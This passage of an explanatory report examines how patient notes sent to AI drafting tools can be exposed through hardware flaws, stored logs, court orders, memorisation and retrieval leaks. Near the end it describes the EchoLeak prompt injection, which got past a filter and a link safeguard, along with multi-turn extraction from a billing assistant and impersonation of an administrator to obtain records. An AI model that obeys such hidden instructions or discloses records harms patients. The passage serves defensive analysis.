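All of these attacks require physical access to the machine, and TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of its software. If a provider never gives one employee both kinds of access, an attacker needs an accomplice. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also rates machines in closely guarded data centres as more resistant to these attacks. At a hospital that puts a sealed server in its own basement, the administrator may hold both the password and the key to the room, so the hardware offers less protection there than in a large data centre, contrary to the usual argument for keeping patient data in-house.

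However, a guarded building does not block every route to the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering with modules in transit, and access compelled by a government.

### What the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the attacks work. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD also called them out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. SecurityWeek reported that both companies had responded similarly to the Battering RAM researchers.

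The makers' position is consistent, since their threat model never promised protection against an attack on running hardware. But confidential computing is usually sold on the claim that the customer no longer has to trust the cloud provider, and a hospital administrator who reads that in a brochure is unlikely to know about the exception for people who can open the server. The exception was also easier to accept when people thought an attack was far more expensive.

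A repair will take years because, as Chuang and colleagues report, Intel has said it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update. Until new hardware arrives, Chuang and colleagues recommend checking where a machine is, or accepting only specific processors that the customer knows are in a secure building.

AMD's technology also had weaknesses that attackers could exploit without physical access to the server. In September 2026, *Mior* demonstrated a software-only attack that let a malicious hypervisor read and change a sealed machine's memory or forge its attestation reports. *SKYFALL* used leftover data in the processor's cache to recover information from sealed machines, and AMD assigned it an official vulnerability number. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older processor generation,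 EPYC Milan.

These attacks are more worrying for a hospital than the interposers because an engineer who controls the hypervisor can carry them out, and SEV-SNP is meant to exclude that adversary. For Ms Marsh's hospital, the processor generation and the age of the firmware may matter more than physical security. The issue is current because Google's first confidential version of its own AI chip, the TPU, runs alongside fifth-generation AMD processors, as TechRadar reported in *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* in November 2026. Chuang and colleagues had extracted signing keys from a sealed virtual machine on that generation.

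### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Attestation can also fail without anyone breaking a chip. A report shows which software a machine is running, but the hospital needs to know that this machine is the one at the other end of its connection. In a diversion attack, the hospital checks a legitimate server's report, then encrypts the notes for a different, compromised machine.

A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The weakness affects working systems, including the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI. It also allowed Chuang and colleagues to borrow a GPU's attestation from another computer. In *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, the security firm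 CENSUS examined the same kind of problem on Google Cloud, where a customer must establish trust in the Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU together. A hospital should ask its provider how it ties the two reports to each other and to the connection.

### Who can still see Ms Marsh's data

Hospitals can rent this hardware, but the deployments in Groningen and Aarau relied instead on a contract in one case and the hospital's own server in the other. Aroua and colleagues recommend TEEs, but their recommendation is not evidence that a clinical service uses them. A hospital whose vendor advertises "confidential" AI should ask which steps, from the gateway to the GPU, take place inside the sealed machine. If the gateway decrypts the prompt before it reaches that machine, the gateway's operator can read Ms Marsh's notes.

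Even if the hardware has no flaws, sealing the server doesn't stop staff with access from reading prompts on the hospital's side. Someone watching the network still sees the same message sizes and timing. Another customer can still probe a shared cache if the provider serves both customers from one sealed machine.

The finished letter is decrypted when it reaches the hospital. It goes into Ms Marsh's record and to her family doctor, and everyone with access to either can learn that she has HIV. The software in the sealed machine also has the notes in readable form. If its developers made it save conversations so that users can return to them, it will still do so when it runs inside the TEE, and attestation will correctly show that nobody has changed the software.

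## Stored conversations: vendors, outside intruders and courts

An app that saves conversations can expose them even if nobody attacks the model or the server it runs on. In early 2026, a security researcher known as Harry found that strangers could open the database behind Chat & Ask AI, a chatbot app for phones. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, Harry had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. Fu and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that personal context stored by chatbots has already leaked.

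### An open database

Codeway, the app's developer, kept the conversations in Firebase, a Google service that gives app makers a ready-made database. Phones connect to such a database directly, so its protection depends on Security Rules, in which the developer specifies who may read what. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) explains that developers often leave these rules set to public, which lets anyone with the project's web address read, change or delete the data. 404 Media gives a slightly different account, in which Firebase makes it easy for anyone to register as an "authenticated" user and then reach the app's storage. In both accounts, an intruder needs no stolen password and no contact with the language model.

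Harry analysed a sample of one million messages from 60,000 users. Each user's file contained their complete chat history with timestamps, the model they had chosen and the name they had given the chatbot. Some users had asked the chatbot about suicide. The totals come from Harry, though 404 Media also saw emails about the case. Codeway fixed the fault within hours of hearing about it, and there is no report that anyone else copied the data first.

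Harry also scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same fault in 103. Malwarebytes does not explain how Harry chose the apps, so the share among all iPhone apps may be lower, but the mistake is clearly common.

Chat & Ask AI is a wrapper, an app that passes its users' messages to models from other companies, in this case OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Even if all three had deleted every message immediately, Codeway's copy would still have been open to strangers. A gateway between a hospital and a model provider is in a similar position, so the provider's promise to delete Ms Marsh's notes covers only the provider's copy.

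### An order to keep deleted conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training their models on its articles, and other news organisations joined later. The publishers wanted logs of ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In January 2025, they complained to the court that OpenAI was deleting some of these logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge, refused to order OpenAI to keep all the logs, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

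By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would set those chats aside without an order. Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), dated 13 May, therefore required OpenAI to preserve all output log data that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

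According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. It stored the chats saved under the order separately, where only a small, audited legal and security team could open them.

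The order could have affected a hospital in two ways. If the hospital's drafting tool used OpenAI's API on ordinary terms, OpenAI kept the letters from the summer of 2025 past their normal deletion date. If a doctor pasted a letter into a personal ChatGPT account and deleted the chat the same evening, OpenAI kept that too. The order was addressed to OpenAI, so it probably did not cover prompts that Microsoft processed on Azure, where OpenAI has no access to them.

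OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, mostly news sites, wherever the requests came from.

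The logs that OpenAI later had to hand over were different ones, as the dates show.

| Conversations | When people wrote them | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chats and API content due for deletion | April to September 2025 | Keep them in a separate store |
| Random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations | December 2022 to November 2024 | Remove identifying details and give the publishers access |
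| A further 88 million logs | Before OpenAI added a filter against repeating protected text | Agree with the publishers how to remove identifying details, then hand them over |

The sample of 20 million conversations excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). But it could have included notes that a clinician had pasted into a personal account. Any one conversation was unlikely to be in the sample, because OpenAI held tens of billions. If it held 20 billion, the sample included one in a thousand.

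Wang thought three safeguards dealt with the privacy concerns: the smaller number of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting what the publishers could do with them (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). Stein agreed in January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's argument about its users' privacy (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). A March order then covered the 88 million further logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

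OpenAI says it has resisted much larger demands. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the newspaper first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, and that OpenAI has set up access controls to stop the newspaper copying or printing irrelevant ones. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that the publishers asked the court in July 2026 to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. Such an accusation gives a company a reason to delete less, whether or not it is true.

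The publishers' lawyers, who are outsiders, obtained readable text by asking a judge, without having to reconstruct prompts or time replies. Neither network encryption nor a sealed server would have prevented this, because the company could read the logs itself.

### How many copies one letter leaves

Suppose that Ms Marsh's hospital buys its drafting tool from a small company, which reaches the model through a gateway. Dr Okafor's single click could then leave these copies outside the record system:

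| Where the copy is | Why someone keeps it | Who may be able to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting tool's database | Doctors can return to earlier drafts | The tool company's staff, and strangers if the access rules are wrong |
| Gateway's logs | Staff investigate faults and billing disputes | The gateway operator's staff |
| Provider's abuse-monitoring logs | The provider looks for misuse | Authorised employees, and perhaps contractors |
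| Compliance software | The hospital searches conversations for leaks or legal evidence | Hospital lawyers and security staff, and the software's supplier |
| Backups of any of these | Staff restore data after a failure | Whoever manages the backups |

Each company has its own deletion schedule, and deleting a letter from a live database does not remove it from last week's backup. A court or an intruder could still obtain the letter until every copy is deleted.

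Compliance software may well hold that copy. OpenAI lets Enterprise and Edu customers connect their ChatGPT logs to outside tools that search documents for lawsuits, watch for sensitive data leaving the organisation, or collect security records. Anthropic's compliance service keeps transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions run on users' own computers for six years by default, unless the customer has set a shorter period. It keeps them for 30 days if the organisation has turned on Anthropic's HIPAA settings. Sessions that run in the cloud have no default time limit, so Anthropic's *API and data retention* is worth reading before an analyst at the hospital uses one of these apps with patient records.

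The contractors in the table are harder to assess. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at third-party companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The allegation concerns a consumer product, so it is weak evidence about hospital services. But a hospital that receives a promise about a provider's "authorised employees" should ask whether the phrase includes contractors.

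### What "zero data retention" leaves out

Hospitals can negotiate stricter terms with the large providers. None of those terms mean that the provider keeps nothing at all.

| Service | Stricter terms on offer | What the provider may still keep |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention, subject to approval | Images flagged as possible child abuse material, and content that some features store in order to work |
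| OpenAI's models on Azure | Modified abuse monitoring, subject to approval | Prompt caches, for up to 24 hours with the newest models |
| Anthropic's API | Zero data retention, or a HIPAA-ready service with a business associate contract | Whatever it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse, and the results of its safety checks |

Without such terms, OpenAI keeps its usual 30-day logs. A Microsoft employee gave the same limit for Azure in a forum answer (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

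OpenAI's modified abuse monitoring keeps customers' content out of the monitoring logs, except for image and file inputs in rare cases. Even with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review and report them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that US law requires the company to report apparent cases. A children's hospital that sends clinical photographs to the model should ask how often the software flags such images by mistake, because a reviewer outside the hospital would then see a patient's photograph. OpenAI also keeps records of administrative changes, such as new users and access keys, but these do not contain prompts.

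Anthropic defines zero data retention as not storing customer data after returning the answer, except where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse. It offers HIPAA readiness as a separate arrangement, so a hospital that signs up for one does not necessarily get the other. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that check requests for harmful content. A result reveals much less than a clinical note, but a self-harm flag on a request from a psychiatric ward could still be sensitive.

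These terms also change. Anthropic now calls the arrangement "Legacy" zero data retention. Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* includes what appears to be the company's support text, which says the requirement applies to customers with zero data retention and to those who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If that copy is accurate, a hospital with zero data retention that upgrades to one of these models would have its prompts stored for 30 days, even if it buys access through a cloud company. OpenAI planned to start introducing what it calls Private Safety Processing in September 2026 and promised to explain what this means for existing commitments. A hospital should check the terms again whenever it changes models.

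Zero data retention protected customers from the 2025 court order because Wang required OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise delete, and it had no logs for these customers. Both companies' terms allow for legal obligations, so a future court could demand more, but it would have to order the provider to start recording conversations, which is a bigger step than ordering it to stop deleting them. These agreements don't bind the drafting tool's maker or a gateway, so each needs its own terms.

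### What the law requires a hospital to consider

In the United States, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, covers all electronic PHI that a hospital creates, receives, maintains or transmits. The hospital must accurately and thoroughly analyze the risks to that data and protect it against "reasonably anticipated" threats. When it chooses safeguards, it may consider its size, its technical capabilities, the cost, and how likely and how serious each risk is. A small rural hospital need not adopt every safeguard that a university hospital does, but it must still analyze its risks.

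Every business associate (in the example above, the maker of the drafting tool, the gateway operator and the model provider) must sign a contract with the hospital and similar contracts with its own subcontractors. The contract limits what the company may do with the data and requires it to protect the data, report breaches, and return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible. It can't protect Ms Marsh's letter from a court, because a business associate may still disclose what the law requires.

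Encryption does not remove the need for a contract. In its 2016 guidance on cloud computing, HHS states that a company that stores only encrypted patient data, and does not have the key, is still a business associate, because encryption does not stop the company from losing or corrupting the data. By the same reasoning, a provider that runs a model in a TEE and cannot read the prompts still needs a contract with the hospital.

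These rules probably did not cover Chat & Ask AI. Its users typed in their own information, and HIPAA generally does not apply to an app that no hospital or insurer has hired. But if Dr Okafor had used such an app for Ms Marsh's letter, the hospital would have been responsible for sending Ms Marsh's data to a company it had no contract with.

HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule on 6 January 2025. The current rule lets a hospital forgo encryption if it documents why encryption would be unreasonable and uses a suitable alternative. The proposal would require encryption with few exceptions. Hospitals would also have to inventory their technology, map how patient data moves through it, and obtain written confirmation every year that their business associates have the required technical safeguards. For a drafting tool, the map would have to include the gateway and the provider, which a hospital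 may never have listed in one place.

The proposal is not law. HHS has moved it from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions" and delayed the expected date from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), which stresses that these dates are only projections. Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) leaves open what form the final version will take. In the meantime the existing rule applies, and it already requires a thorough risk analysis, so a hospital has little reason to wait before drawing the map.

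European law requires a broader assessment. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hospital must assess the impact on patients before it starts processing that is likely to put them at high risk, which the regulation says includes large-scale use of health data. The assessment covers security and whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, so a European hospital would have to justify sending nine days of notes when a shorter extract might be enough. If the risk remains high after safeguards, the hospital must consult the regulator before going ahead.

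The OpenAI case is also relevant to that assessment for European hospitals. For four and a half months, an American court's order overrode deletion requests, including those from European users. The later agreement released most of the European users' data from the order, but a hospital could not have known in May 2025 that this would happen.

### Are side channels "reasonably anticipated"?

The Security Rule does not define "reasonably anticipated" threats. Databases left open and employees reading logs plainly count, since both have happened many times. It is less clear whether the phrase covers attacks that use message sizes, cache timing or power readings, because nobody has shown that an attacker used any of them against real patients.

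One argument for including side-channel attacks in the threat model is that suppliers have already responded to them. OpenAI and Microsoft changed their streamed messages after the Whisper Leak study, and NVIDIA advised customers to turn off power readings on partitioned GPUs. Fu and colleagues describe how Linux developers restricted access to a processor's power readings after researchers used them to extract encryption keys. The same paper lists four other studies in which researchers identified the model or workload that a neighbour was running on shared hardware. A hospital would struggle to argue that a threat was unforeseeable if its own supplier had warned about it in writing.

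The argument against message padding is that hospitals have limited staff and much more frequent problems. HHS received almost 70,000 reports of small unauthorised disclosures in 2024, while none of the side-channel studies measured how often anyone attempts such an attack. An engineer working on padding has less time to check who can open the logs.

A hospital that anticipates a threat does not have to adopt an expensive defence, because the rule lets it weigh likelihood and cost when deciding what to do. Sending letters in one piece, giving each department its own cache and turning off GPU telemetry are mostly settings or purchasing decisions. The three threats they address belong in the analysis, and leaving them unaddressed would be hard to justify. For an attack that requires someone to open a cloud company's server and insert a circuit board, the hospital can ask the provider who has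 access to the machines, record the answer, and accept the remaining risk. This interpretation is based on the rule's wording, and regulators have not yet tested it.

### Removing identifiers before sending

The hospital can reduce what all the copies reveal by replacing names and record numbers with placeholders before the text leaves its systems, then restoring the real details in the finished letter. An intruder who opened the drafting tool's database could not search it for "Helen Marsh", and a court that ordered the provider to hand over its logs would receive the placeholders.

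HIPAA recognises two ways to de-identify patient data. The hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and all dates except the year, as long as it does not know that the remaining information could identify the patient. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. Data that meets either standard is no longer PHI, so the provider can receive it without a business associate contract. Had American law applied, the prompts at the Cantonal Hospital Aarau would not have met the first standard because they still contained admission and discharge dates.

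The software also has to find every identifier. If it catches a share r of them and a record contains n, the chance that it misses none is

P(none missed) = rⁿ

If nine days of notes contain 200 identifiers and the software has a 99% chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9%, it is about 82%. This assumes that misses are independent, but in practice software tends to miss the same nickname every time it appears. Either way, a hospital should expect some prompts to contain a real name, so it still needs a contract with the provider.

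Even perfect removal leaves the medical history. Suppose an intruder has a year's prompts from a hospital with 20,000 discharges, and knows that a woman of 61 spent nine days there with pneumonia. Assume that half the patients are women, one in 60 is 61 years old, one in 30 has pneumonia and one in 25 stays exactly nine days. The expected number of other patients who fit is

20,000 × 1/2 × 1/60 × 1/30 × 1/25 ≈ 0.2

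So about four times in five, Ms Marsh would be the only match, and the record would show that she has HIV. The shares are invented and not really independent, but the first HIPAA method permits all four details, and her neighbour already knows them.

Language models make this kind of matching easier because they can pick up clues from free text. Zhong and colleagues cite research in which models inferred people's location, income and gender from seemingly harmless text with high accuracy. That research used people's own writing, whereas doctors and nurses write clinical notes, so the results may not carry over directly. But notes often mention a patient's job, family and neighbourhood, and a model could combine these details.

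It is difficult to judge how well hospitals remove identifiers in practice. Zhong and colleagues reviewed 464 studies of patient data, and 178 did not report whether they had taken effective steps to protect it. The others often described their methods too vaguely to assess.

Removing too much information also causes problems. In January 2026, Wang complained that OpenAI had over-redacted the 20 million ChatGPT conversations to a degree that was "frankly mindboggling", and told it to redo the work with fewer redactions, as Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) report in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*. Writing a discharge letter requires more detail than a copyright case does. If the software deletes every date, the model cannot determine whether Ms Marsh's fever began before or after she started a new drug. Replacing dates with "day 1" to "day 9" keeps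 the order of events while hiding when she was in hospital.

The placeholders only work if the hospital keeps a list of which name each one stands for. Anyone who obtains both the list and the provider's logs can restore the names, so the list should stay on a hospital system that the drafting tool's maker cannot reach. The hospital can delete Ms Marsh's entry once Dr Okafor has signed her letter.

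## People who can only send the model text

Someone who can only type into a chat window can't open a log, copy a cache or ask a judge for records, so they have to get patient data from the model's answers. Tahera and colleagues count such people as outsiders, but a ward clerk with a login to the hospital's assistant may also have only this access.

Patient data in an answer can come from notes the developers used to train the model, records the software fetches to answer a question, or the current conversation. A drafting tool that receives one patient's notes at a time can repeat only those, unless its developers also trained the model on other patients' notes. An assistant that searches the whole record system can expose much more patient data to an adversary.

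### Notes in the training data

A model can reproduce some of its training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, measured how much this reveals about individual patients. They further trained an open nine-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes (about one billion tokens) from 26,948 patients of small American family practices. The notes still contained names.

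They then simulated adversaries with different amounts of prior knowledge. For each patient, they gave the model what the adversary would know, had it write a clinical note, and checked whether the note revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses.

They scored the results with AUROC. Each patient gets a score for how strongly the generated note points to HIV. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with HIV scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

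| What the adversary already knows | Average of six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same, with the patient's name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same, with the name and some medication | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, birth date, last visit, provider and location | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| The same visit details, with the reason for the visit | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
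| The same, with the doctor's account of the illness | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Public facts about a patient gave results close to guessing. When the details of one appointment were included, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one passage copied from the patient's own records. On average these notes drew on 2.81 different records, so a single visit date could bring up text from other years. A billing clerk, a relative or anyone who sees an appointment reminder might have these details.

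A model may also guess a diagnosis from age and sex. To rule this out, Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same test on patients whose notes were not in the training data, matched by age, sex and number of notes. For HIV, the AUROC was 0.32 higher for patients in the training data. That puts the AUROC for the other patients at about 0.50, so the model revealed nothing about their HIV status.

The AUROC of 0.82 is calculated only from generated notes that mention the diagnosis, so it measures how well a mention separates patients with HIV from those without. An adversary will often get no mention, since an average of 32% of notes mentioned HIV across all levels of knowledge.

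When the prompt included the appointment details, the model was right every time it attributed HIV to a patient. But the test group contained only about 109 people without HIV, so by the rule used earlier for network traffic, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 in 109, or 2.8%. About 1% of the patients in the training notes had HIV. If the model revealed it for half of them, querying 1,000 patients would produce 5 correct disclosures and up to 27 false ones. An adversary who asked about every patient in a practice could therefore be wrong most of the time. False alarms are less of a problem for Ms Marsh's neighbour, who already suspects something and asks about only one person.

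### Copied text that reveals nothing

The researchers counted a token as memorised if it was in a run of at least 30 tokens that also appeared in the patient's notes. Clinical notes contain a lot of standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient does not have, and a model can reproduce a long run of it without revealing anything. With the appointment details, 36% of the memorised tokens were template text of this kind. In the section where doctors review each body system, the share was about 87.5%.

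Of the memorised passages, 45% appeared in the notes of more than one patient, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients.

Copying within one patient's record has the opposite effect, because models memorise repeated text more easily. Doctors often paste old text into new notes. Of the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. If Ms Marsh's doctors copied "HIV positive" forward every day for nine days, a model trained on her notes would process it nine times in each pass through the data.

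The study is strong evidence that a model can leak diagnoses this way, but weak evidence of how often hospital models do. Ronaghi and colleagues included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, left the names in, and tested the model before the further training that turns it into a chat assistant. That training might suppress copied notes or make the model more willing to answer questions about patients. A hospital that rents a general model can avoid the problem by not letting the vendor train on its notes.

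### Was this record in the training data?

Some adversaries only want to find out whether a developer trained the model on a certain record, an attack researchers call membership inference. If a hospital trained a model on patients of its HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was used would reveal their diagnosis.

Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tried this on Llemr, a model that answers questions about hospital records. They took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 that it had not been trained on. For each answer they calculated the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicted the words:

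loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(tₖ), over the n tokens of the answer

p(tₖ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Text from the training data tends to have a lower loss. The average loss was 1.96 for training pairs and 2.22 for the others, but the two groups overlapped so much that the AUROC was only 0.54.

At a 1% false alarm rate, the attack found 1.46% of the training pairs, compared with 1% for guessing. It flagged 146 pairs correctly and 100 wrongly. With reworded questions, which an adversary without the exact text would have to use, it found 1.59%.

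The adversary also needs the probability of every token, which a chat window does not show. Llemr leaked far less than the model Ronaghi and colleagues studied, but the results are compatible because the training data differed. Llemr's developers used de-identified hospital data and trained it on questions and answers, while Ronaghi and colleagues trained on whole notes with names attached. Nemecek and colleagues also judged each question-and-answer pair separately. A patient may have many pairs, and combining their weak signals might work better, but they did not test this.

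### Records fetched for an answer

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a store of documents, adds the best matches to the prompt, and has the model answer from them. This makes the answers more accurate, but it also gives the model details that the question did not ask for.

*MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests how often private patient details end up in a model's answer. The researchers took published case reports, which contain no names, and had a language model add invented private facts about mental health, stigmatised behaviour, living conditions or a patient's public profile. Another model then wrote medical questions that could be answered better by using those facts. In one example, the patient lives in a car without a refrigerator for the prescribed injections. An answer leaks this if it mentions the car instead of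 just recommending proper storage for the medicine.

The table gives the share of answers that revealed at least one private fact, without and with an instruction to protect privacy. Another model rated the usefulness of the answers from 0 to 5.

| Model | No instruction | With instruction | Usefulness with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 54.6% | 4.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 61.4% | 4.60 |
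| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 4.63 |
| Med42-v2-70B, a medical model | 89.2% | 83.6% | 4.60 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 85.5% | 85.6% | 4.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.4% | 93.2% | 4.32 |

The instruction worked best on details that could identify someone directly. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it cut the share of these inserted details that leaked from 36.1% to 6.2%, but the share of inserted mental health facts that leaked fell only from 88.3% to 61.1%.

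Limiting answer length reduced leaks more than the instruction did. A 100-word limit on GPT-5-nano cut the share of leaking answers from 54.6% to 14.8%, while usefulness fell only to 4.53. Further training on privacy-conscious answers lowered the share for a small medical model from 85.5% to 50.5% and made its answers more useful. Random changes to the model's choice of words lowered the share further, to 31.3%, but usefulness dropped from 3.87 to 3.03.

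These percentages depend on an automatic judge. In a sample checked by nursing researchers, the judge flagged 63.7% of answers as leaks, while the researchers flagged 47.3%. For GPT-5-nano, the judge flagged fewer answers than the researchers did (28% against 41%), probably because it misses leaks in long answers. The benefit of the 100-word limit may therefore be larger than measured.

Some of these answers may not be leaks. Guan and colleagues count a private fact as leaked whoever is asking, but a doctor planning a discharge should know that the patient has nowhere to store the medicine. They also wrote the questions to make the private facts useful, which raises the leak rates. The test is more informative for answers that will be passed on to someone else. If Dr Okafor asks the assistant for wound-care instructions to send to a home-care company, the company does not need to know that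 Ms Marsh has HIV.

### Wearing an assistant down

In other cases the outsider is the one asking questions, and the patient's record is already in the assistant's prompt. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) simulates a hospital's billing assistant that answers an insurer's questions about a claim. The assistant's prompt contains the patient's information and a list of which items it can share, which includes the diagnosis, for example, but not the family's medical history.

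A second language model played the insurer's representative and tried to obtain the family history in up to 100 exchanges. After each answer, it revised its plan and asked about something related, while keeping the conversation polite and apparently about the claim. It succeeded with 15 of 20 invented patients, and human reviewers found one more leak that the automatic check had missed. An earlier method that made separate attempts without remembering previous answers succeeded with 3 of the 20. In ordinary conversations about a claim, the assistant finished in two to five exchanges without leaking anything.

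The assistant can also leak a fact without stating it. In one conversation it mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the adversary, another model, correctly inferred depression. The adversary was right in 70% of cases when the target was the patient's mental health. But it also attributed a condition to every patient who had none, so a person using this method can be confident in a wrong answer.

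The groups were small, and the assistant ran on an open model from 2024, so current models may be harder to attack. But adversaries also succeeded more often with stronger models, in 55% of cases with an eight-billion-parameter model and 90% with a 70-billion-parameter one. A hospital therefore cannot assume that upgrading its own model will be enough to stop these attacks.

### Instructions hidden in a document

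With prompt injection, an adversary can hide instructions in a document and wait for an employee's assistant to read and follow them, without using the assistant directly. Tahera and colleagues left this attack out of their threat model for inference.

The best-documented case involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs reported a flaw, later named EchoLeak, that let an outsider obtain this data by sending a single email. The email's instructions were worded as if for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts. When the recipient later asked Copilot a work question, it fetched the email along with other relevant material, followed the instructions, and put private data into the address of a link or image on the attacker's server. *EchoLeak*,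 by Reddy and Gujral, reports that the attack also got around a safeguard that removes links from answers.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reported that Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw and said no customers were affected. The official vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), also lists no exploitation. The case shows that a widely used commercial product was open to the attack, but not that anyone stole records.

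The software developer Willison (2025) attributes such attacks to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people, and a way to send data out. Dr Okafor's drafting tool reads Ms Marsh's notes, which may include an imported referral letter, but its only output is a letter that he checks and sends to her family doctor. A hidden instruction in the referral could dangerously distort the letter, for instance by adding a false diagnosis, but it could not easily send her notes to a stranger.

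HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) describes a clinical tool that did have all three. In autumn 2025, researchers at this security company examined an AI assistant that writes up consultations for more than two million patients a week. Hidden instructions in an imported record could make the model produce output that a PDF-making program trusted. An attacker could then use that program to reach the vendor's passwords and two weeks of transcripts. Despite its title, the paper gives no sign that criminals used this weakness. HiddenLayer does not name the vendor or report a fix, and it sells products against this kind of attack, so its account is weaker evidence than EchoLeak.

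*Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that nobody had publicly documented a large healthcare breach caused by an attack specific to generative AI.

### Limiting what the assistant can open

A filter for hidden instructions has to recognise every version of them, and the EchoLeak attack got past one such filter. Limiting the assistant's access reduces the harm even when the filter fails. BJGP Life's *Prompt injection attacks* warns that an agent with wide access could expose a general practice's whole database. Under least privilege, where the assistant can read only the current patient's record, a successful attack exposes one patient. The same limit stops curious staff from searching other charts through the tool.

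How well a limit on patient data holds depends on where the hospital enforces it. *Permit*, a 2026 study, tested a model that answered questions from medical records and was told in its prompt what each user could see. When a user pretended to be an administrator, the model revealed forbidden information in 14.0% of cases. *Permit* (2026) reduced this to between 1.0% and 2.2% by enforcing the permissions through changes to the model's internal numbers. Even 1% is a lot in a hospital that handles thousands of questions a day. If the database enforces the permissions, the model never receives the records a user may not see, so it can't reveal them.

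An assistant may have good reason to open sensitive records for some tasks. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, tested whether agents open them only when necessary. In 374,000 trials, five models worked on clinical tasks with invented patients and could call a tool that returned the patient's identifying details. Most tasks did not require the tool. The researchers planted unique markers in those details to detect whether the details later appeared in the answer. They also varied how strictly the prompt limited access and how the user phrased the request.

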